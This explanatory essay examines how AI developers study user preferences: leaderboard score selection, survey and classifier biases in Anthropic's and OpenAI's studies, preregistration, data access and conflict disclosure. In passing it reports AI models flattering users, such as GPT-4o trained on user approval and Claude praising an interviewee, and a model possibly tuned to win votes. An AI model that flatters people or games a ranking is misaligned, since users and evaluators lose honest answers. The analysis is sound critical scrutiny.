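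The developer's unwanted messages could come from the assistant's instructions or from its training. If an instruction favours messages that bring people back, the developer can delete it and see whether the unwanted messages stop. GPT-4o had no known instruction to flatter users, and its flattery came from training on what they approved of. A booking company could similarly train an assistant on past sales from a site that always listed its sponsors' flights first. The assistant might then recommend those flights even if its prompt never mentioned a sponsor, and the company could sincerely say that the assistant had learned what customers choose.

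## What AI developers publish about user preferences

The ratings that helped make ChatGPT too flattering came from OpenAI's own users. Developers also compete publicly on user preference at Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and journalists, researchers and developers follow the ranking.

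### Choosing the best of 27 scores

A model's score depends on which models it beats as well as how often it wins. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the first beats the second with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) ÷ 400))

Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model and could then publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The study found no private tests by academic labs.

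Private testing can raise the published score even if every version is equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some versions get lucky, and the developer publishes the luckiest. To see how large the luck can be, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, which gives the following averages:

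| Equally good versions tested | How far the best score is too high, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 |

A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of contests instead of 50%, which few users would notice. But it can change a model's rank considerably, since four other models ranked between the two identical copies. Publishing only some scores can mislead readers even if each score is a fair measurement, as happened when companies left antidepressant trials unpublished.

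### The operator's reply

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was only noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes its best score takes advantage of this noise.

LMArena had a stronger objection to the reported size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the table, because quadrupling the number of votes halves the standard error, and with a standard error of 5 points the best score of 50 would be about 11 points too high.

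The advantage also shrinks after launch. Suppose a version wins a private contest partly by luck, with a score that is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes. That luck won't carry over to votes from new users, so the combined score will be about 10 points too high after 1,000 new votes and about 5 points too high after 3,000.

New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer designing a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that Meta may have used a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users got. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models. It does if voters prefer the best model, but people also tend to like flattery, so they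 may vote for a worse model that flatters them.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. LMArena was defending its own site, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers disclosed this and said that Cohere had tested private versions only to measure the advantage of doing so. LMArena replied that any developer could run such tests, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models in 2025.

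Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The site, now called Arena, updated its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* in April 2026. Developers can still test several versions and see the results privately, but Arena now labels a score preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A developer that lists a model before releasing it must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

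The best-of-many problem also arises inside companies. OpenAI chose the flattering version of GPT-4o from several candidates, so its measured lead was probably somewhat too large. A company can check for this by testing the chosen version again on new users.

### Who answered Anthropic's questions

A vote between two answers shows only which one someone preferred. To learn what people hoped for from AI, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week of December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes the answers of 80,508 people in 159 countries.

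One version of Claude asked a fixed list of questions and added its own follow-ups. Other programs built on Claude sorted the answers into categories. Claude also picked out quotations, which a small team of researchers reviewed.

By Claude's count, 67% of participants viewed AI positively. With so many people, the margin of error from random sampling is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the participants weren't a random sample. Suppose half of all users view AI positively, and 2% of those who do accept the invitation, compared with 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, 1,000 positive people and 500 others would take part, so 67% of the participants would be positive.

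Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found Claude useful. One participant published a full transcript in *anthropic research subject #80,508* and described the invitation as a pop-up in the Claude app, which people who had stopped using Claude were unlikely to see.

### What Claude asked

The interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. Its main question was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, which assumes they want AI to do something. Only 1% named nothing. In the published transcript, Claude also praised the participant's answers, calling one "beautifully articulated".

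Anthropic concedes that the order of the questions may have encouraged positive answers, but argues that order can't explain all the results. People who valued a benefit of AI also tended to fear the matching harm, and the strength of this link varied by topic. This is a reasonable defence of the finding that hope and fear go together, but it doesn't show that 67% is the right figure for all users.

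Many people first said they wanted to get more work done. When Claude followed up by asking what that would make possible, some talked about having more time with their families. Anthropic concludes that most people's hopes come down to wanting AI to help them live better. Such a broad wish gives little guidance about any particular feature, since the developer in the earlier example could claim that its unwanted messages help people live better.

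Participants disagreed about how much initiative an assistant should take. An American entrepreneur wanted one that would "proactively identify what I need and then fix that thing for me". The participant who published the transcript disliked tools that rewrite a user's instructions and asked, "If AI is going to do what it wants, then why am I here?" Anthropic quoted the entrepreneur but not the other participant. It had more than 80,000 interviews to choose from, so the omission alone doesn't suggest bias. But the two quotations show how easily a developer could find a sincere quotation to support either policy.

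### How Claude sorted the answers

Sorting the answers required more inference. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns about such inference in its guidance for a related tool, which classifies ordinary conversations. If a researcher requires Claude to state every user's attitude to running, Claude may classify someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running. The interview study, however, allowed for missing answers and recorded about 11% of participants as having no concerns.

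The choice of scale can also affect the result. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude used a 1-to-7 scale to rate how AI had changed each person's productivity. A 1 meant less productive, a 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasing gains. The average was 5.1. The same analysis used a more balanced scale for speed, where 1 was much slower, 4 was no change and 7 was much faster.

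If AI ruins one person's work and transforms another's for the better, their average is 4 on either scale. A 4 means no change on the speed scale but a gain on the productivity scale. Anthropic explained the scale openly, and it probably made little difference here, since only 3% of participants reported a negative or neutral effect. But 42% gave no clear indication either way, so the 3% depends on what people happened to mention.

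### Which findings were unwelcome?

Anthropic published many complaints from its study participants. About 27% worried that AI was unreliable, 22% that it would harm jobs or the economy, and 22% that people would lose control over their decisions. One participant said that Claude had reinforced a false view of family problems. Another compared confiding in Claude to having an emotional affair. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

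An alarming result can be consistent with Anthropic's interests. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much office work. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a finding that people fear for their jobs supports what the company already says in public. The complaints about Claude are better evidence of candour, because they could put customers off.

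Some of the results could also support opposite decisions. While 11.7% of participants complained that AI was too restricted, 10.8% complained that it was too agreeable. A developer could cite the first figure to justify loosening its model's limits and the second to justify having the model push back more.

Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of its methods, the totals and selected quotations, but they would need the interviews themselves to check how Claude sorted them. Anthropic released the data from an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, but it has good reason to be more cautious with the larger study, in which people described illness, grief and war. Anthropic's terms for the December interviews let it use the answers to improve its models, so it has a practical use for accurate answers beyond publishing the results.

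### OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a large study published by OpenAI of what its users do. A language model sorted a sample of messages so that no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Only 1.9% of conversations were about relationships and personal reflection.

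Chatterji and colleagues' study is in one respect easier to check than Anthropic's interviews, because they published most of the instructions they gave the model and tested them on public conversations. But their sample has large gaps. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the sample excludes people under 18, business accounts and anyone who wasn't logged in.

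The least certain result concerns whether users were satisfied. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that "good" interactions had become four times as common as "bad" ones by July 2025. These labels were a model's judgement of how satisfied the users were. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blogger's critique, reports that the labels were tested on just 149 conversations and that the people who checked them barely agreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.13:

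*κ* = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If two people each called 80% of interactions good and 20% bad, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a kappa of 0.13 would mean they agreed about 72% of the time. A model may apply its own standard more consistently than people do, so a trend in its labels could still be real. But if people can't agree on which users were satisfied, it is hard to know what the model's labels measure.

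*How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the study, draws broader conclusions. About half of all messages asked for information or advice, and the announcement cites this and the high ratings for those messages as evidence that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. It also says that wider use of ChatGPT supports OpenAI's belief that access to AI should be a basic right. Counting messages can't establish such a right, or even show whether the advice was good. Industry-sponsored drug studies have a similar weakness, since their conclusions match their results less often than other studies' conclusions do.

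### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, the second author of the usage study, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the study came out. That December, *WIRED* reported that four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might harm the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving, including Cunningham. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reprints a long extract from the *WIRED* report.

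OpenAI denied suppressing research. According to eWeek, spokesman Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he added that because OpenAI builds the technology it studies, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes, and that it should build solutions as well as raise problems.

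Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding what to do about job losses. It works less well as a rule for publishing research, because a finding may be true and useful long before anyone has a solution.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, had already complained when he left in October 2024 that so many people reviewed the company's publications that he found it hard to publish on every topic important to him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for managing political crises. This is a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, even if Lehane never influenced a study.

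The public evidence of suppression is thin. *WIRED*'s sources were anonymous, Cunningham declined to comment, and the published accounts don't identify a study that OpenAI held back. But OpenAI's point about expansion doesn't rule out suppression, since a larger team can publish more favorable findings and still withhold unfavorable ones. The team had recently reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Even if that figure is correct, readers would need to know whether the team had also estimated how many workers might lose their jobs.

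Zoë Hitzig, who also co-wrote the usage study, resigned in February 2026 over advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig thought OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes but didn't object to advertising itself. That disagreement was about the product and doesn't support the claim that OpenAI withheld research. The usage study can't show how people feel about the ads, because its data end months before OpenAI began testing them.

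### Comparing developers' studies with independent ones

There is no known systematic comparison of developers' studies of AI users with independent ones. Researchers who measured the funding effect in medicine could compare many trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. But AI developers hold most of the data on how people use AI, so outsiders often have to study different people.

Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* describes a *Washington Post* analysis of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 458, the newspaper classed 21% as creative writing and role play, while OpenAI's study put games and role play at 0.4%. This gap is almost no evidence for or against a funding effect, such as OpenAI playing down an embarrassing use of its product, because the *Post*'s category also includes creative writing and the people in WildChat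 aren't typical ChatGPT users.

A fairer comparison would have independent researchers and a developer answer the same question using the same kind of data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial that came close to this, in which the company let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the groups could publish results that Anthropic disliked.

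A group at Stanford University found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Another group, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and now employs Cunningham, chose a question about coding that overlapped with Anthropic's own research.

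METR hadn't finished its analysis when Anthropic described the trial in August 2026. Once METR finishes, readers will be able to compare its answer with Anthropic's. One pair of studies can't measure a general tendency, though, and Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted. Agreement between the two answers would be reassuring about that particular question, but it wouldn't show what a group Anthropic had turned away might have found.

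## Registering studies and giving outsiders the data

An outside check like METR's can't reveal a study a developer dropped, or a measure it changed after seeing the results. Medical journals and regulators have faced the same problem with drug companies for decades. They have tried making researchers register their plans, having outsiders repeat the analysis, and sharing the underlying data.

### What happened when journals required registration

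Preregistration means publicly filing a study's hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before the results are known. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journals announced that its members would publish a clinical trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials that began from July 2005, with a short grace period for those already running. A public registry lets readers find trials whose results never appeared and check which outcome the researchers originally planned to measure.

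Oostrom found that psychiatric drugs did better in trials funded by their makers, and tested whether this advantage shrank after the rule. It fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the rule to about 0.07 in trials published after 2005. Trials in the main US registry showed no sponsorship effect on average, compared with 0.19 standard deviations in unregistered trials. But only about 70 of the trials were registered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials is significant only at the looser 10% level.

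Registration may not be the only cause of the improvement. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring many trials to report their results, and attitudes to secrecy were changing too. But Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of trials complied with the law, and as of 2020 the government had never fined anyone for breaking it.

The change was more abrupt in heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body:

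| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, almost half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

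The government paid for most of this research, so it doesn't measure the funding effect. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those still found no benefit. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Still, the 12 trials show how much freedom investigators give up when they name the main outcome in advance, regardless of who funds the study.

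### Late filings and changed outcomes

Some researchers register late or not at all. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports on 425 published trials whose main result could be classed as favourable or not. Of the 35 unregistered trials, 31 (89%) were favourable, compared with 251 of the 390 registered ones (64%). Teams that ignore the registration rule may be careless in other ways, so the missing registration may not be the cause of the difference.

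The same study grouped the unregistered trials with those registered only after the investigators had begun collecting data on the main outcome. In both cases, the investigators could have changed that outcome without leaving a trace. Of these trials, 76% had favourable results, compared with 64% of those registered earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant by the study's standard.

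Even registering a study on time does little unless someone compares the plan with the published paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. One of the 2020 election studies of Facebook and Instagram did disclose its departures, about three dozen of them. Many departures are sensible, because researchers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong. But each one gives them a chance to leave out an unwelcome result, and readers have to judge them one at a time.

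### What the developer would file

The assistant's developer believes that people who switch off its messages are often glad to keep getting some of them. It could register a test of that belief as follows:

| Item | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who switch the messages off in March and volunteer for the trial, including those who later cancel |
| Comparison | A random half get no messages, and the other half get the ones the developer's model selects |
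| Signal | A yes or no to "Should the assistant keep sending you these even though you switched them off?", sent by email so that it reaches people who have left |
| Time span | Twelve months, with one analysis at the end |
| Decision rule | Keep sending only if clearly more than 75% of those who got messages say yes, counting anyone who doesn't reply as a no, and if they are at least as satisfied with the assistant as the other half |
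| Result that counts against the developer | Anything less, in which case "off" will mean off for everyone |

The last row matters most because, without it, a developer that got a disappointing answer could call the test inconclusive and keep sending messages while it ran another one.

The rule for missing replies also matters. Suppose 1,000 people get the messages, 700 reply, and 560 of those say yes. If the developer counts only the replies, 80% said yes, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and the messages would pass. If it counts missing replies as no, the share falls to 56% and they would fail. The second rule is harsh, since some people who like the messages will ignore the email. A developer could defend a gentler rule, but only if it chose that rule before seeing the results.

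The trial sends messages to people who have declined them, so the developer ought to get their agreement first. But those who agree probably mind the messages less than those who refuse. An unfavourable result would therefore be especially convincing, while a favourable one would be weak evidence about the users who refused.

Registration also cannot settle whether 75% is the right threshold. Even at 80% approval, one person in five would get messages against their wishes. But the developer would at least have to state openly in the filing how many such people it is willing to accept.

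### Thousands of routine tests

A large software company may run thousands of A/B tests a year, many on details like the colour of a button. Writing a full plan for each would be slow, and the few important filings would be hard to find among the rest.

Much of the registration could be automatic. To run a test, the developer's software already has to store who is in it, what differs between the groups and when it started. The software could also require a main measure and an end date, then lock the entry and add the result when the test finishes. The developer would write a full public plan only for tests it meant to cite to users or a regulator, or to use to justify an override.

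In the earlier example of 40 tests of useless messages, anyone who saw the whole log would recognise that the one apparent benefit was probably luck. The log need not reveal unreleased products, because a registry can publish the number of tests the company has entered and keep the details sealed until a feature launches.

A developer could still experiment privately and register only the test it expected to succeed. If the registered test uses new users, it will catch most lucky results, because a useless message that succeeded once by chance has only about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit again. It won't catch design bias, because a test too short to detect later annoyance will miss it again. If the developer registers an analysis of data it has already examined, registration doesn't guard against lucky results either.

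### The first look at Instagram's data

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers have results, and the journal commits to publishing whatever they find. This removes a reason to chase exciting findings, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that a company that holds the data could run the analysis privately first and offer to cooperate only if it liked the answer.

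Meta is using registered reports in a pilot with the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes transparent research. The pilot, announced in 2024, lets academics study the well-being of teenagers and young adults on Instagram (Center for Open Science, 2024). According to the Center's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers get no data until an independent editorial board has accepted their study plan. Meta decides only which data it can supply, without knowing who is asking or what they hope to test, and doesn't choose the studies.

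These rules address much of the concern that Meta could look at the data first. The academics recruit their own participants and ask them about their well-being, so Meta can't know the answers in advance. The academics then link those answers to Instagram records with each person's consent.

But Meta knows what its earlier research found, and it controls which data researchers can get. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers can't ask which posts people saw. In Meta's own research, material close to the theme of eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Researchers who could only count posts, without knowing what was in them, couldn't find that difference. Meta has a respectable reason for the limit, since the posts often belong to people who never agreed to take part, but the limit affects the evidence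 in the same way whatever the reason.

The choice of topics could have a similar influence. Meta and the Center for Open Science jointly issued the call for proposals, which lists four topics. The center describes all four in terms of how Instagram use is associated with well-being, and none is about whether a particular feature should exist.

Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) lists records of push notifications and account settings, the part of the pilot most relevant to the developer's messages. An outside team could use these records to study how notifications relate to people's moods. But each consent covers at most 30 days, and researchers who want more must ask again. A single 30-day window could easily give the wrong answer, as it would have in Facebook's year-long notification experiment.

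The pilot's disclosure rule is worth copying. When the board accepts a plan, the researchers' data request and Meta's response normally become public, so readers can see what Meta refused. Other academics can later get access to repeat the published analysis, but not to study a new question.

### A second analysis

A registered plan is only useful if researchers follow it. In 2005 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) began to require a second analysis of company trials if only the sponsor's own statisticians had analysed the data. A statistician at a university or a similar institution had to do the second analysis.

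Elizabeth Wager and colleagues reported in 2010 that *JAMA* published fewer industry-funded trials after the rule took effect, but found no comparable fall at two rival journals. *JAMA* dropped the requirement in 2013.

The reason for the fall is unclear. Some companies may have feared what a second statistician would find. Others may have just disliked the cost and delay, and sent their papers to a journal that didn't require a second analysis. The fall doesn't show whether the second analyses changed any results, but it suggests that one journal can't impose a demanding safeguard alone when authors can publish elsewhere.

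A developer has even more freedom because it can publish on its own website without a journal. The demand would have to come from someone it can't avoid, such as a regulator or a large customer.

If the developer handed over its data on the messages, an outside statistician could apply the filed rule and would soon notice if someone had left out the 300 people who never replied. But this check would not reveal a wrong measure or a mistake made before the data reached the spreadsheet, such as staff filing the comment "please stop this" under "general feedback". The statistician would have to read the comments to find that kind of mistake.

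### Study 329

The best-known case of outsiders reexamining a trial's original records concerns paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. In 2001 a child psychiatry journal published Study 329, a trial sponsored by the drug's maker in which 275 adolescents took paroxetine, an older antidepressant, or a placebo. The article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the company, by then called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for suppressing and misreporting trial data. The settlement required GSK to publish its internal report on the trial, which ran to thousands of pages. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion over a range of civil and criminal charges, including unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and allegedly helping to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article.

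Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, then reanalysed the trial and concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for this group. The BMJ, which published their work, gives the main differences for the 93 patients on paroxetine:

| | Original article | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 265 | 481 |
| Suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | 5 | 11 |

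Some of the difference came from how the original investigators had labelled events. The reanalysis team had case report forms, which doctors fill in for each patient, for about a third of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the forms let the team reclassify events it thought had been miscategorised, such as suicidal behaviour recorded as "mood lability". A statistician with only the coded table could have repeated every calculation correctly and still counted five events.

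Reclassifying events takes judgement, and the people doing it weren't neutral. One of them, Jon Jureidini, had campaigned for years against the original article. That is a reason to let others see the same forms, but GSK's terms made this difficult. The team read 77,000 pages through a remote portal, where they couldn't print or download anything and had to take notes by hand. The agreement also barred them from posting the patient data. *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data* (2015) reports GSK's response that it had helped the team by providing the detailed data, and that it publishes all its results, good or bad.

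Access to the data did not quickly correct the record. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that other papers had cited the original 451 times, some approvingly. The journal attached a warning only in 2025, ten years after the reanalysis. In March 2026, a judge dismissed the lawsuit seeking a retraction, and the journal's own review was still open the following month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

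The developer's equivalent of a case report form is what users wrote when they complained, cancelled or switched the messages off. If the developer keeps only a satisfaction score, nobody will be able to repeat this kind of check later.

### Europe's right of access

A lawsuit forced GSK to release its internal report. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a more regular way to get company data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

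The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, so by late 2026 the system was only about a year old. Another part of Article 40 covers public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to such data.

The law lets researchers use the data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to mental well-being and to consumer protection. The Commission's examples of data they might request include the results of A/B tests, so in principle a researcher could ask for all 40 tests of the messages instead of only the one the developer quotes.

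It is less clear whether the law covers AI assistants. Article 40 applies only to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, so that feature is large enough. But an assistant that answers from its own training and sends reminders isn't obviously a search engine or a platform. Even if the Commission designates an assistant's search feature, the developer could argue that the designation doesn't cover the assistant's unprompted messages. Article 40 would more clearly apply to an assistant built into a designated social network.

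The data that outsiders receive may be incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier programme in which academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After they had published several papers, the data turned out to lack nearly half the users whose political preferences had been identified. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect similar trouble under the European law. For the messages, researchers could ask some users to download their own records, then compare those records with what the developer supplied.

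### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have two serious objections to sharing their data with outsiders. The first is privacy, which matters more for an assistant than for most products because people tell it about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Removing names wouldn't make these conversations anonymous.

Secure facilities reduce the risk. In the Instagram pilot, researchers work on a French data centre's system, which controls what they can take out. Unlike the reviewers of Study 329, they can run ordinary statistical software on the records. The objection is also much weaker for some questions than for others. To find out whether people wanted the messages, a researcher needs the date each person switched them off, the dates of later messages, and the answers to a survey, but not the conversations themselves. Reading complaints is more intrusive, but the developer could ask people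 for permission when they submit one.

The second objection is that outsiders might expose trade secrets. A developer might reasonably want to hide how its model predicts who will welcome a message, since a competitor could copy it. But it matters who decides whether the objection is valid. In the Instagram pilot, Meta can refuse to share extra data on the ground that it might reveal confidential information. Under Article 40, a company can ask the regulator to change a request for the same reason, but it must suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs. The regulator then decides whether to change the request.

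### Who decides what evaluators publish

AI developers and outside evaluators had a similar dispute in autumn 2026. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome evaluators working inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for this work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

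Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A third person, who knew of past dealings, said that information a company regards as secret can also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

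Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, though it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

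Anthropic's distinction between new and trusted firms makes some sense, because a new firm is more likely to misread a technical result or reveal a secret by accident. Rights to correct errors and remove specified secrets would address these risks without giving Anthropic the right to approve the whole report. A new firm that wants to become trusted also has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, which will decide whether it does.

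OpenAI's approach is better for readers, but even with a note that something is missing, they can't know whether it was a line of code or the main finding. An independent referee who could see the deleted passage would solve this, much as the regulator does under Article 40.

These evaluators mostly look for dangerous behaviour in models, and the reports don't cover studies of what users want. A team studying the developer's messages would still need much the same contract, and could more easily separate the secrets from the findings. The developer could remove the details of how its model picks recipients, but would have no comparable reason to remove the share of people who said they wanted the messages to stop.

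## Disclosing conflicts and separating money from research

Safeguards such as registries and data access take work to run and require companies to hand over information they would rather keep. Disclosure is much easier. A researcher or adviser with a conflict of interest declares it, keeps the money, and leaves the audience to take it into account. Journals, medical associations and financial regulators rely on disclosure, and psychologists have tested how advisers and audiences behave after a conflict is disclosed.

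### A jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for more accurate estimates. Before answering, they read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict, a note in large bold type under the suggestion explained how the adviser earned money. Advisers also recorded their own best guess in private, with a bonus for accuracy. Cain's dissertation gives the averages for 147 students and six jars, which were worth $18.16 on average:

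| | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

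Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when their conflict was undisclosed, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators who were warned of the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which was not enough to offset the $4 increase. They also earned less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

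The average answer after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right only because students tended to undervalue the jars. Inflated advice raised the average towards the true value, even though individual answers were further off. A second experiment avoided this problem by using house prices, which people judged better. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

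Loewenstein and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. They may inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it, or they may feel that a warned audience can protect itself. The evidence for the first reason is mixed, since some advisers became more restrained. The second has better support, because people judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

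Sah later repeated the house-price experiment and again found more biased advice after disclosure. In the repeat alone, disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, but when Sah combined the results of both experiments, disclosure had lost them money.

### Knowing about a conflict and complying anyway

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Most advisers who stood to gain from the worse draw recommended it. Of the people they advised, 52% took the bad advice when the adviser's interest was kept quiet and 81% took it when the adviser disclosed that interest, even though disclosure made them trust the advice less. They didn't want to seem distrustful or to deprive the adviser of a reward.

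In a related experiment, 84% of people followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it. Letting people reconsider after the adviser had left also cut compliance from 88% to 50%. The advisers were human, and people may not feel that awkwardness with software. Still, a developer that wants to tell users how it profits from an assistant's messages should probably do so on the settings page, where users can decide without the assistant asking them to stay.

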